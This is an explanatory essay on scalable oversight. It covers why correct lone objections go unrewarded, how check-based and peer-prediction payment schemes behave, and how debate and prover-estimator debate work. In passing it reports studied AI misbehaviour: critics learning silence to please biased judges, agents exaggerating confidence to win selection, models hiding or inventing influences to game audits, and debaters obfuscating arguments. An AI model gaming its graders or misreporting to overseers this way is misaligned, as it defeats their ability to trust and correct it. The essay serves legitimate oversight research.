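# Rewarding Correct Minority Objections in Scalable Oversight

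## Why a correct objection can go unrewarded

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks the supervisor cannot fully check alone. The phrase dates from 2016, when Amodei and colleagues used it for the problem of making limited human oversight go far enough in training a model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis from people's limited attention to their limited ability, and defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Both problems arise in software, where AI systems write more code than people can read closely, and some of it is too difficult for the people who must approve it to evaluate.

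Most proposals help the supervisor by adding a *critic*, a person or model that reads the work and may raise an *objection*, meaning a specific claim that something in it is wrong. A *judge*, also a person or model, decides whether to uphold the objection. Occasionally someone runs a *check*, an expensive test that reveals whether the objection was right, such as running the program or repeating the experiment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses about the simplest version of this arrangement. A strong model proposes an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge decides.

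How much AI companies already use such scalable oversight protocols depends on what counts as one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using one in production. But *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI, and Trębacz has presented that system in a talk as scalable oversight in practice.

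### Four approvals and one objection

Suppose five reviewers read a small patch to a program that opens image files. The new code copies a block of data whose length comes from the file, and a comment above it reads "length already checked by caller". Four reviewers approve. The fifth traces the callers, finds one route that skips the check, and writes that a crafted file could overwrite memory. She is right. But the route is obscure, building a file to prove it would take a day or two, and the team has other patches waiting, so probably nobody will ever test her claim.

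*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a similar case from a 31-day bug-hunting campaign that Agarwal ran alone with teams of AI agents. The agents unanimously rejected a suspected overflow in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they believed triggering it would take a file of at least 174 MB, which no attacker could plausibly deliver. Agarwal overrode them and gave another agent a different brief. That agent found a 4.8 KB file that triggered the overflow, and the flaw is now listed in the public register of vulnerabilities.

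The usual argument for siding with the four is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and errs independently of the others, a majority vote of five is right about 94% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the panel grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions as voters being equally competent, being more likely to be right than wrong, choosing between exactly two options, and voting without influence from one another or any external factor. Panels of reviewers are most likely to break the last assumption, independence.

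Reviewers have *correlated errors* when they tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that, before anyone reads the patch, it is as likely to be flawed as sound, and that four reviewers approve it and one objects. If the reviewers are independent and each is right 80% of the time, each vote shifts the odds by a factor of four. The objection cancels one approval, and the other three bring the odds to 64 to 1 in favour of the patch. Now suppose the four who approved all relied on the comment about the caller, so that they are either all correct or all wrong. Their approvals together count as one vote, which the objection cancels, so the odds are even.

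In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List argue that Condorcet's independence assumption would require jurors' votes to be linked only by whether the defendant is guilty. But real jurors, like the members of many expert panels, all see the same evidence, so adding more jurors does not help if that evidence is misleading.

AI reviewers may share training data as well as evidence. In another part of Agarwal's campaign, more than eighty agents endorsed a claim about a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. All of them had made the same false assumption about what it means when a decryption step appears to succeed. A fresh instance compiled the library, ran three test cases and refuted the claim. This is one person's unreplicated case study, but larger measurements are consistent with it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective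 Votes*, estimated that nine model judges were worth about two independent votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes that such panels increasingly do fact checking and code review.

Even so, a lone objector is not usually right. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), when three models split two to one, the model in the minority was correct in about a quarter of cases. It would therefore be a mistake to ignore lone objectors or to believe all of them.

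### Where the reward disappears

Suppose the fifth reviewer is 90% sure the flaw is real. The team pays her 100 for an objection it upholds and deducts 20 for one it rejects, and she values the effort of writing the objection at 10. Approving the patch takes no effort and earns nothing. If every objection were checked, objecting would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 − 10 = 78 to her, so she would object.

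Instead, the team may leave the decision to a judge who shares the majority's mistake. The lead engineer has read the same comment and reached the same conclusion, and upholds perhaps one such objection in ten. The expected value of objecting is now 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 − 10 = −18. The calculation now uses her guess about how the engineer will rule instead of her 90% confidence that she is right.

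Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the supervisor's own judgement decides their pay. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* describes a simple version of the model. A boss wants to know some number and has a rough estimate of it, and an employee can work to get a better one. If these two estimates are all anyone will ever learn about the number, the boss can only reward the employee for reporting a number close to his own. An employee with some idea of the boss's estimate then has a reason to move the report towards it. This pressure comes entirely from the boss's need to pay for effort, not from vanity or bullying. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest.

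The objector can also go unrewarded because nobody ever checks her objection. The team votes four to one to merge the patch, and her comment stays in the thread. She loses 10 for the effort, or 30 if the team counts unconfirmed objections as false. The flaw may surface two years later, but she can be rewarded then only if someone remembers that she raised it.

Last, her pay may depend on agreeing with others. Suppose the team pays each reviewer 25 for every colleague whose verdict matches. She then earns 100 if she approves and nothing if she objects. Paying for agreement is a natural choice when answers are hard to verify. The ESP game, an early online project for labelling pictures, similarly gave two players points when they typed the same word for an image. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, point out that a player who recognises a woodcock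 may do better to type "bird", because the partner may not know woodcocks. They prove that paying for agreement supports an equilibrium in which people report what is common knowledge between them. They also prove that no scheme without verification can reliably draw out anything more specific, unless its designer assumes something about how the participants' information is structured. Here, all five reviewers can see that the patch looks fine, but the other four may not have noticed the skipped check.

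### Silence as a trained habit

In each of these cases, the reviewer does best to approve, and to skip tracing the callers next time, since tracing them took longer than writing the report and earned her nothing. The team then loses her search for problems as well as her reports of them. It can't tell that this has happened, because a reviewer who didn't look submits the same approval as one who looked and found nothing.

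A model can learn this without reasoning about it, because reinforcement learning makes outputs that scored well more likely and outputs that scored badly less likely, whatever the scores were based on. The clearest studies come from a method that directly rewards agreement. In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, a model answers the same question many times, and the training procedure treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that matches it. If 40 of 64 attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other 24 reach the right one, only the 40 wrong attempts earn a reward.

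*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong answer that wins the vote can become more likely, take a larger share of the next vote, and so become harder to dislodge. How far this goes is less certain. *SIMIT* (2026) proves that when the majority is wrong, a majority-vote reward pushes the probability of the correct answer below where it started. In that model, though, a fixed reference anchors the updates, and longer training alone does not make that probability collapse.

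Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual mathematics problems while training three small models. The models got worse at 21.6% of the problems and newly learned 0.7%, a ratio of about 31 to 1, and they rarely recovered on problems that had gone wrong. Average scores still rose because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve. The damage varied greatly with ability. On one benchmark, the weakest model got worse at 53.8% of the problems and the strongest at 0.8%. Majority rewards therefore do little harm to a strong model on easy problems, but scalable oversight is concerned with problems that are hard for the model.

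These experiments concern answers to mathematics problems, so applying them to critics requires a further inference, though it seems a small one. If a judge rejects nine in ten correct objections of a certain kind, a critic trained on the judge's verdicts will score better by reporting "no issues found" and will learn to do so.

### Three goals that pull apart

People who want to protect dissent often have different goals. Some want the objector to speak, some want the group to reach the right answer, and some want to keep false objections (objections to something correct) from overwhelming everyone. A scheme can achieve one of these goals and fail at the others.

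Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, separate speaking from persuading with a small model of group discussion. Agents who disagree with the visible majority hide their view at some rate *c*. Those who hide it come to adopt the majority's answer privately at a rate *a*. When dissent does become visible, it turns wrong answers into right ones at a net rate *γ*. A small correct minority grows only if the corrections outpace the conversions, that is, if (1 − *c*)*γ* is greater than *ca*, which puts the critical rate of hiding at

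*c*\* = *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

With the researchers' illustrative values of *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, a correct minority can persuade the others as long as its members hide their view less than about 55% of the time. If the others hardly ever reconsider, *γ* is close to zero, and even a minority that nearly always speaks will fail. When the researchers made every agent state its own view, the gain from discussion rose for only one of the four language models they tested. The other three already gave the same answers in public as in private. Paying the fifth reviewer to write her comment would get it written, but the other four might still not change their votes.

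The flood of false objections is already a practical problem. By Agarwal's account the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, permanently closed their bug bounty after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed ones below 5%, and in March 2026 the bounty platform HackerOne paused a programme covering open-source software for similar reasons. OpenAI's code reviewer accordingly aims to raise a finding only when it is worth a developer's time. Trębacz and colleagues write the value of a finding as

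P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm,

and they chose to miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a noisy reviewer. By this formula the fifth reviewer should certainly speak, since she is probably right and the flaw is serious. Nothing in her own pay reflects the cost she would save, however. And someone still has to find out whether a finding was correct. Developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which is an encouraging figure, but it records what the developers decided. A true objection that a developer waves away looks the same in it as a false one.

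Fines for false objections reduce their number, but they also make objecting more expensive for everyone, including the person who is right. How heavy a fine an honest objector can bear depends on what determines her payment. A check serves her best because it pays her for being right whatever her colleagues think, but somebody has to pay for it and will do so only some of the time. A judge's verdict is much easier to get, and debate, trained critics, many bounties and some market schemes rely on one. Her payment then depends on whether an argument can persuade a judge who starts out on the majority's side. Without a check or a judge, payment can be based only on the other reviewers' reports. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) names two main challenges for payments of that sort, one of which is getting truthful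 reports from people who believe they are in the minority.

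## Paying for objections that are only sometimes checked

The fifth reviewer would like a check to settle whether she is right, but her team can afford only a few. Let *p* be an objector's confidence that she is right, *R* the reward if a check confirms her objection, *C* the penalty if a check refutes it, *q* the chance that the team runs a check, and *k* the cost of her effort. If nobody runs a check, she earns nothing. Objecting then beats silence when

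*q*[*pR* − (1 − *p*)*C*] > *k*.

With the earlier figures (90% confidence, a reward of 100, a penalty of 20 and an effort cost of 10), the bracket is 88, so she should object if the chance of a check is above about 11%.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) derives the same condition for an AI auditor that decides whether to flag another model's answer, assuming every flag is checked. The approach comes from the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 treated crime as a calculation that weighs the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. The auditor's confidence depends partly on how often the other model is wrong. As that model improves, flags become less likely to be right, until the auditor no longer gains by auditing. The model then has less incentive to avoid errors, and they return. In the basic version of the theory, no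 fixed set of rewards keeps answers good and audits few, as a supervisor would want.

They therefore let a controller change the rewards while they trained two small coding models, one to solve problems and one to audit the solutions. The solver submitted wrong answers on 29% of problems, down from 62%, while the share stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. But the auditor's catches also fell, and much of the gain came from the solver declining to answer when it was unsure. With one training run per method, the results are modest evidence that adjusting rewards helps and little evidence about whether good objections earned more.

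### Scaling payments up when checks are rare

Suppose a less certain reviewer is 60% confident, the reward and the penalty are both 10, and she values her effort at 0.5. If the team checked every objection, she would gain 6 − 4 − 0.5 = 1.5 on average. If it checks one in twenty, she expects only 0.05 × (6 − 4) = 0.1 from the checks, which is less than the value of her effort, so she stays silent. Even a reviewer who was certain would only break even, because she would expect 0.05 × 10 = 0.5.

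The standard remedy is to divide the payments by the chance of a check. Here that means multiplying them by 20.

| | Every objection checked | One in twenty checked | One in twenty checked, payments × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and penalty | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Average gain after effort | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.5 |
| Confidence needed to object | 52.5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Standard deviation of payment | 9.8 | 2.2 | 44.7 |

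Scaling the payments restores both the average gain and the confidence an objector needs, but it makes her income much more erratic. Her expected total gain reaches the standard deviation of her total earnings after about 43 objections with full checking, but only after nearly 900 with scaled payments. After 20 objections, there is a 36% chance that the team has checked none of them.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, measured this effect in groups of six language-model agents that reported their confidence in their own contributions. Auditing one contribution in ten left the expected incentives unchanged, but it multiplied the variance of payments by 15.4 on a web-search task and by 30.1 on a database-diagnosis task. No audit took place in just over half of cases, which is about what six independent one-in-ten chances would give. The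 variance grows more than tenfold because scaling also makes the predictable part of an agent's pay depend on chance. Their proof that honesty remains the best policy assumes risk-neutral agents, who care only about average pay, whereas a person who relies on the income would also care about the variance.

The team may also be unable to collect a penalty of 200. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can retest a few of them. In one example, the teacher retests each student with a tiny probability *ε* and gives anyone caught lying a grade of −2/*ε*. This keeps students honest with almost no retesting, but few schools would allow it. Under *limited liability*, a cheat can lose the reward but nothing more.

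Meir and colleagues calculate how often a teacher must retest students when penalties are capped. If every honest student is to receive exactly her true score, the probability of retesting a student who claims a score of *t* must be *t*/(*t* + *ξ*), where *ξ* is the largest possible penalty. For a claimed score of 1, the teacher must retest every time under limited liability, where *ξ* = 0, half the time if the penalty can reach 1, and 5% of the time if it can reach 19. The teacher can retest less often by guaranteeing everyone a minimum grade, because students then gain less by lying, but weak students get more than they earned. Meir and colleagues prove that no scheme can improve on this trade-off while keeping honesty optimal and never punishing an honest student.

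A cap on losses causes similar trouble for objections. Suppose the reviewer can lose no more than 10, but the team still raises the reward to 200. Objecting is then worthwhile at any confidence above about 10%, which encourages many false objections. A reward of 28 would bring the threshold back to about 53%, but only because writing an objection takes effort. Someone who can produce objections without effort would submit them at 26% confidence. The AI-generated reports that overwhelmed curl's bug bounty probably took little effort to produce.

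Limited liability matters less for AI critics, because a training procedure can assign a model any negative score. Variance remains a problem. Agarwal and colleagues warn that weighting rare reviews by the inverse of their probability makes estimates of a system's performance noisy. No multiplier helps if *q* is zero, for example because an objection persuades the team to abandon a plan and nobody finds out how it would have gone.

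### When the check is a judge's opinion

The analysis so far assumes that a check reveals the truth. Often the team can only ask a judge, who upholds valid objections with probability *s* and invalid ones with probability *f*. An objector with confidence *p* then expects the judge to uphold her objection with probability *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, which replaces *p* in the inequality.

Suppose *s* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.1. The judge is somewhat useful, since he is four times as likely to uphold a valid objection as a false one. But if the reward equals the penalty, even an objector who is certain she is right expects 0.4*R* − 0.6*R* = −0.2*R*. She stays silent even if the judge rules on every objection, and raising the reward and penalty together only increases her expected loss from objecting.

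The team can fix this by making the reward larger than the penalty. Valid objections earn money on average if *sR* exceeds (1 − *s*)*C*, which requires *R*/*C* to be above 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. False objections lose money on average if *fR* is less than (1 − *f*)*C*, which requires *R*/*C* to be below 0.9/0.1 = 9. The ratio the team chooses between these bounds determines how confident someone must be for objecting to be worthwhile. Leaving effort aside, a ratio of 3 requires confidence above 50%, while a ratio near 1.5 requires near certainty and one near 9 requires almost no confidence. Effort and rare checks raise both bounds. For example, with a penalty of 10, an effort cost of 0.5 and one objection in twenty reaching the judge, the bounds become 4 and 19.

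A ratio can satisfy both bounds only if *s* is greater than *f*. The lead engineer in the earlier example upheld one in ten valid objections. If he also upholds one in ten false objections, both bounds equal 9, and no payment based on his rulings can reward valid objections while deterring false ones. The team then needs another judge or a way to change this one's mind.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a related condition for reinforcement learning in which the training procedure scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. With a noisy grader, the model improves if the grader accepts good answers more often than bad ones, learns nothing if the two rates are equal, and gets worse if the grader accepts bad answers more often. A judge with *s* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.1 meets this condition whatever the ratio of reward to penalty. The ratio still matters for a critic, because the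 result compares only good and bad answers, and a critic can also say nothing. If a valid objection scores −0.2*R* on average and silence scores zero, training will favour silence.

The values of *s* and *f* also change as a critic learns. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in automated grading, concludes that the harm depends more on whether the model can find and reproduce an error than on how often the grader errs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrongly rewarded answers that the model can reproduce may stall it or make it collapse. The synthesis rates this evidence as strong only in a narrow range of settings. Suppose a critic discovers a style of false objection that the judge upholds 30% of the time. At a ratio of 3, each such objection earns 0.3 × 3*C* − 0.7*C* = 0.2*C* on average, so the critic gains by making them. A team training a critic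 would therefore have to keep measuring *f* on the objections the critic currently makes.

### Checks or colleagues' reports

Under *spot-checking*, a trusted evaluator examines a random sample of reports, and the scheme pays the reviewers who wrote them according to whether they were right. The other reviewers can receive a flat payment or be paid by peer prediction, which pays for a report according to how it relates to other people's reports. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) show in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that peer prediction can require more checks than a flat payment, even though it uses more information.

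Their main example is students grading one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully, which takes effort but gives her useful evidence of its quality, or she can glance at something like its length or formatting, which takes no effort. In the simplest version of the model, glancing gives her no information about quality, but every student who glances sees exactly the same thing.

With a flat payment for unchecked reports, a student can ignore what the others do. Suppose she values the effort of careful reading at 1, and a checked report earns her 10 on average if she reads carefully and 5 if she only glances. She does better by reading carefully once the chance of a check is above 20%. Now suppose unchecked reports are paid for agreement. They earn 10 each if everyone glances, because they all agree, and 8 on average if everyone reads carefully, because careful readers sometimes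 differ. With 20% of reports checked, students average 7.4 each after effort if they all read carefully and 9 if they all glance. The teacher would have to check more than about 43% of reports before the students did better by all reading carefully.

Gao and colleagues prove that when a scheme rewards people in this way for agreeing on what they can see at a glance, it needs at least as many checks as a flat payment does to make honest work the best outcome for everyone. They show that a dozen existing peer-prediction schemes meet this condition under mild assumptions. The comment in the image-file patch, "length already checked by caller", is much like an essay's formatting, because all five reviewers can read it without effort and agree on what it implies.

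Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, take a more favourable view of peer prediction. They define a scheme's *spot-check equivalence* as the share of tasks a spot-checker would have to verify to motivate effort equally well. In their simulations, 50 workers labelled items, with error patterns taken from a real crowdsourcing dataset. When workers put in 60% of full effort, paying them for agreement motivated effort as well as checking more than 60% of the tasks. Several more elaborate schemes were equivalent to checking a little less than 50%. The equivalence of peer schemes was far lower when workers put in little effort, because each worker's colleagues were too unreliable to compare her with.

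The two results differ mainly because of their assumptions. Gao and colleagues fix the payment for a checked report, so it can't rise as checks become rarer. They also add up payments task by task, while Xu and colleagues pay workers by rank, which often motivates effort at lower cost. For a correct minority, the most important difference is how people report when they don't try. Lazy workers in the simulation guess at random, so they disagree and earn little, whereas Gao and colleagues' lazy students all see the same thing and agree perfectly. Xu and colleagues accept that such effortless agreement could be a strong criticism of peer prediction, since someone labelling chatbot answers can tell how authoritative an answer sounds much more easily than whether it is true.

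Spot-check equivalence is also an average over many tasks. The simulated workers err independently, so agreement usually indicates accuracy. But on a task where most reviewers share a mistake, paying for agreement gives the lone correct reviewer nothing, however well the scheme does on average. Under flat pay with occasional checks, she earns the same as her colleagues if nobody checks and more if somebody does.

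### Which reports to check

An evaluator who checks reports uniformly at random spends much of their time on routine ones. In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) instead let the chance of a check depend on what a student reports. Each assignment is either good or bad, and a student earns a reward only if a teaching assistant checks her report and agrees with it.

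In their example, 80% of assignments are good, students and the assistant are each right 90% of the time, and the reward is worth 25 times the effort of reading. A student who reports "good" without reading will match the assistant 74% of the time. Under a uniform scheme, the assistant must grade half of all assignments to make reading worthwhile for students. The optimal report-sensitive scheme checks about 10% of "good" reports and 29% of "bad" ones. Only checked reports can earn a reward, so checking "bad" reports more often makes them more valuable, and a student who doesn't read earns the same on average whichever grade she gives. With three students per assignment, the assistant's workload falls from 50% of assignments to 18%. With ten students, it falls only to 23%, because it is more likely that at least one will report "bad".

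In this model, the optimal chance of checking a student's report depends only on that report, not on whether other students disagree with it. The scheme must sometimes disregard a grade that the assistant has already given. If one student's "bad" report prompted a check and the scheme used the result to pay everyone, "good" would again become the easy choice. The proofs cover only two grades and require the designer to know how common each one is. They also assume that the assistant's errors are independent of the students', which is false if the assistant shares the majority's mistake.

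This suggests that a team reviewing patches should check objections more often than approvals. But extra checks encourage objections only if objectors expect to gain from being checked, meaning that the bracket in the inequality is positive. Otherwise, they discourage objections. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study such a case in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A model reports how strongly each part of a question influenced its answer, and an auditor tests some of these reports by changing the relevant part and seeing whether the answer changes. The tests are noisy, so even an honest report loses some points on average when the auditor checks it. If the auditor concentrates on the parts the model calls important, the model can avoid checks by calling nothing important.

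A simulated agent that maximised its score did this for 37% of the influences. When Zhang and colleagues added a bonus for each reported influence, the agent invented influences instead. The agent became fully honest when checks were made regardless of what it reported, and reserving 10% of the checking budget for such checks made about 98% of its reports honest. Five commercial language models followed the same incentives almost perfectly when the researchers listed the payoffs, but much less closely when the researchers described only the audit rule. A model that has not been trained under a reward scheme may therefore need an explicit list of its payoffs.

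Checking only the most confident critics can encourage critics to exaggerate their confidence. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which the two most confident of six agents gained influence over the result. Telling the agents that selection was rewarded raised their stated confidence by 22 percentage points on average, and 96% of those who could gain a place by exaggerating did so. The researchers then added a *proper scoring rule*, a payment for a stated probability that is highest in expectation when the person states what they believe. Even so, 52% exaggerated enough to gain a place. Under such a rule, a small exaggeration reduces the expected payment very little, while moving from third place to second brings the whole benefit of selection.

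Agarwal and colleagues propose a protocol that can also penalize silence. A judge reviews every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest, and the auditor can lose points for not flagging an error that the random review finds. Suppose a team used this protocol with the 60% confident reviewer, kept the unscaled payments of 10, reviewed one approval in twenty, and fined her 14 if that review found a flaw she hadn't reported. Silence would cost her 0.05 × 0.6 × 14 = 0.42 on average and objecting would cost her 0.4, so she would object. Because she would lose money on average either way, the team would also have to pay her a basic fee for reviewing.

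## How debate rewards an objection

Debate lets the objector choose what the judge examines, whereas in the schemes described so far, the team decides what to check and may not check her claim. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

Two players see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum (one player's gain is the other's loss), and training pushes each player to maximise its chance of winning. Both players may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one. After training, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

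Lying is harder when a debater must state its answer at the start. In a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, where the judge saw only six pixels, an honest player won 89% of games when the liar had to name its false answer in advance and 74% when the liar could change its answer.

### Why the number of approvals drops out

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), if the judge sides with the first player with probability *v*, the first player's expected payoff is *v* and the second's is 1 − *v*. Neither payoff depends on how many other people share either view. When the team paid 25 for each matching verdict, the fifth reviewer gave up 100 by objecting to the patch. In a debate, she faces only the patch's author, and the other reviewers' approvals, however many there are, don't affect her payment unless they influence the judge.

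Irving and colleagues worry that a judge may show *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. One remedy they suggest is a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges, which would help only if most of them don't share the same mistaken belief.

Under a zero-sum payoff, a reviewer who stays silent also loses. Suppose the author claims that the patch is safe, the reviewer accepts this or objects, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If she accepts, the author wins and she gets 0. If she raises a valid objection, she gets 0.4 on average, even from a judge who upholds only 40% of valid objections. With an equal reward and penalty, the same judge gave her a negative average payoff for objecting. But she now also gains by raising a false objection, since a judge who upholds 10% of those gives her 0.1 on average. In this version of debate,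 only the effort of objecting discourages false objections, and the judge has to hear all that are raised.

### Aiming the check

Suppose the dispute over the patch comes down to the claim that all eight functions calling the new code check the length first. In fact, function 7 doesn't. The author has to split the claim in two and stand by both halves, and the reviewer picks the half she thinks is false.

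| Round | The author claims that these functions check the length | The reviewer disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 and 5–8 | 5–8 |
| 2 | 5–6 and 7–8 | 7–8 |
| 3 | 7 and 8 | 7 |

The judge now reads only function 7. If the team had checked one of the eight functions at random, it would have found the fault one time in eight. At the earlier payments, a check was worth 88 to the reviewer on average and her effort cost 10. Objecting is therefore worth 88 − 10 = 78 when she can direct the check, but would have been worth 88/8 − 10 = 1 with a random one. With 1,024 functions, she would need ten choices instead of three, and a random check would almost certainly miss the fault.

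The judge's task also becomes easier, because the lead engineer only has to see whether function 7 checks the length, instead of deciding whether to trust the comment in the code.

This works because one false part refutes the whole claim. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating, where speakers lose points for leaving an opponent's argument unanswered, and they warn that human judges may find the difference unintuitive. In their example, one player states how many primes there are below some huge limit and how many are in each half of the range. The other player points to the half with the wrong count, and they repeat the process on that half until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

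If both players always choose their best move, this single path is evidence about the whole tree of possible arguments. Irving and colleagues prove that such players could help a judge with modest computing power settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. Without an opposing player, the judge could settle only problems in NP, whose correct answers have proofs that are quick to check.

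*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits of the question and transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit made of simple logical operations called gates. One player writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit of *s* gates, this takes about log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

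They prove that for every problem efficient debate can decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They estimate that a million-bit input needs around 20 bits in practice, which is close to the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input. Longer computations can need more. The result assumes that the judge can check one step without error and that the players have unlimited computing power. It also counts only bits, not the time a person needs to understand the disputed step.

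### Flaws that nobody can find

The reviewer beat the author because she knew which half was false at every split. Irving and colleagues assume this knowledge in their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where the claim holds.

They also describe how training might undermine it. Once both players are honest, they get no practice at refuting lies and may forget how, so a player that goes back to lying wins for a while. The auditor in Agarwal, Lin and colleagues' model lapsed in a similar way.

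A harder problem emerged when people played both the debaters and the judge. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that on physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest player says it is prime and argues that it has no factors below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest player knows that one of these claims must be false, but not which one. Splitting the range again doesn't help, and the step the judge finally sees will almost always be true.

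A dishonest debater can do this just as well in ordinary language. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the dishonest debater picks a substantial subclaim that an honest debater might make and that has about an even chance of being true if the main answer is wrong. The dishonest debater argues for it, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has accumulated false claims that make the answer easy to support.

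Suppose the fifth reviewer has a crash report proving that the patch contains an overflow, but the report doesn't show which of 1,024 functions is at fault. She is certain she is right, but she has to guess at each of ten splits, so her chance of reaching the faulty function is 1 in 1,024. With a reward of 100 and a penalty of 20, she loses almost 20 on average, before counting her effort.

The judge can't simply believe her, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that was entirely correct. In both cases, the steps the judge examines look sound. In some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to reach the right verdict, which they thought was probably unreasonable. They concluded that debate can support an argument only if a random search would expose its flaws.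 The argument must be either small or robust enough that only many errors would make it fail.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids the problem by making the player write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a programmer would then have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Debate loses much of its appeal this way, because the players no longer expand only the part they disagree about.

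### Paying for probabilities instead of locations

Their alternative, *prover-estimator debate*, doesn't require the objector to find the flaw. A *prover* defends an answer and splits each claim into subclaims. An *estimator* assigns probabilities to the subclaims, separately and in combination. The prover then chooses a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.

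Until the last round, the rewards depend on whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the estimator gives a 90% probability that all eight functions check the length, and the prover calls this too high. The prover splits the claim into eight, and the estimator's new probabilities imply only a 60% chance that all eight are true. The prover then gains 0.3 on average, multiplied by a weight for that round, and the estimator loses the same amount. If the prover had called the estimate too low, it would have lost that amount instead. In the last round, the human judge's answer replaces the implied probability. The weights increase each round, so the estimator can't gain by misreporting a probability early and having to correct it later. The prover also receives an opening reward, which is larger on average when the estimator gives the prover's answer a higher probability.

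Now suppose exactly one function skips the check and neither player knows which. The estimator gives the whole claim a probability of zero and each function a 7/8 chance of being sound. Whichever function the prover picks, it can say that 7/8 is too low. It will gain 1/8 seven times out of eight and lose 7/8 the other time, for an average of zero. It also gets no opening payment, because the estimator gave its answer a probability of zero. A truthful prover with a suitable argument is guaranteed a positive average payment, so it earns more than a lying one, even though nobody found the flaw.

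Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can always find probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth, using not much more computation than the prover. The extra computation stays small only if each claim is split into a few parts, because their bound includes a factor of 2³*ᑫ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. For eight subclaims, this factor is about 17 million.

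A truthful prover also needs a *stable* argument. An argument has stability *ρ* if its conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. Suppose someone concludes that most studies support a drug because two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so *ρ* is 4. The claim about the eight functions is less stable. If one function chosen at random is faulty, each has a 1/8 chance of being faulty, but the conclusion is certainly false, so *ρ* is 8. With 1,024 functions, *ρ* would be 1,024.

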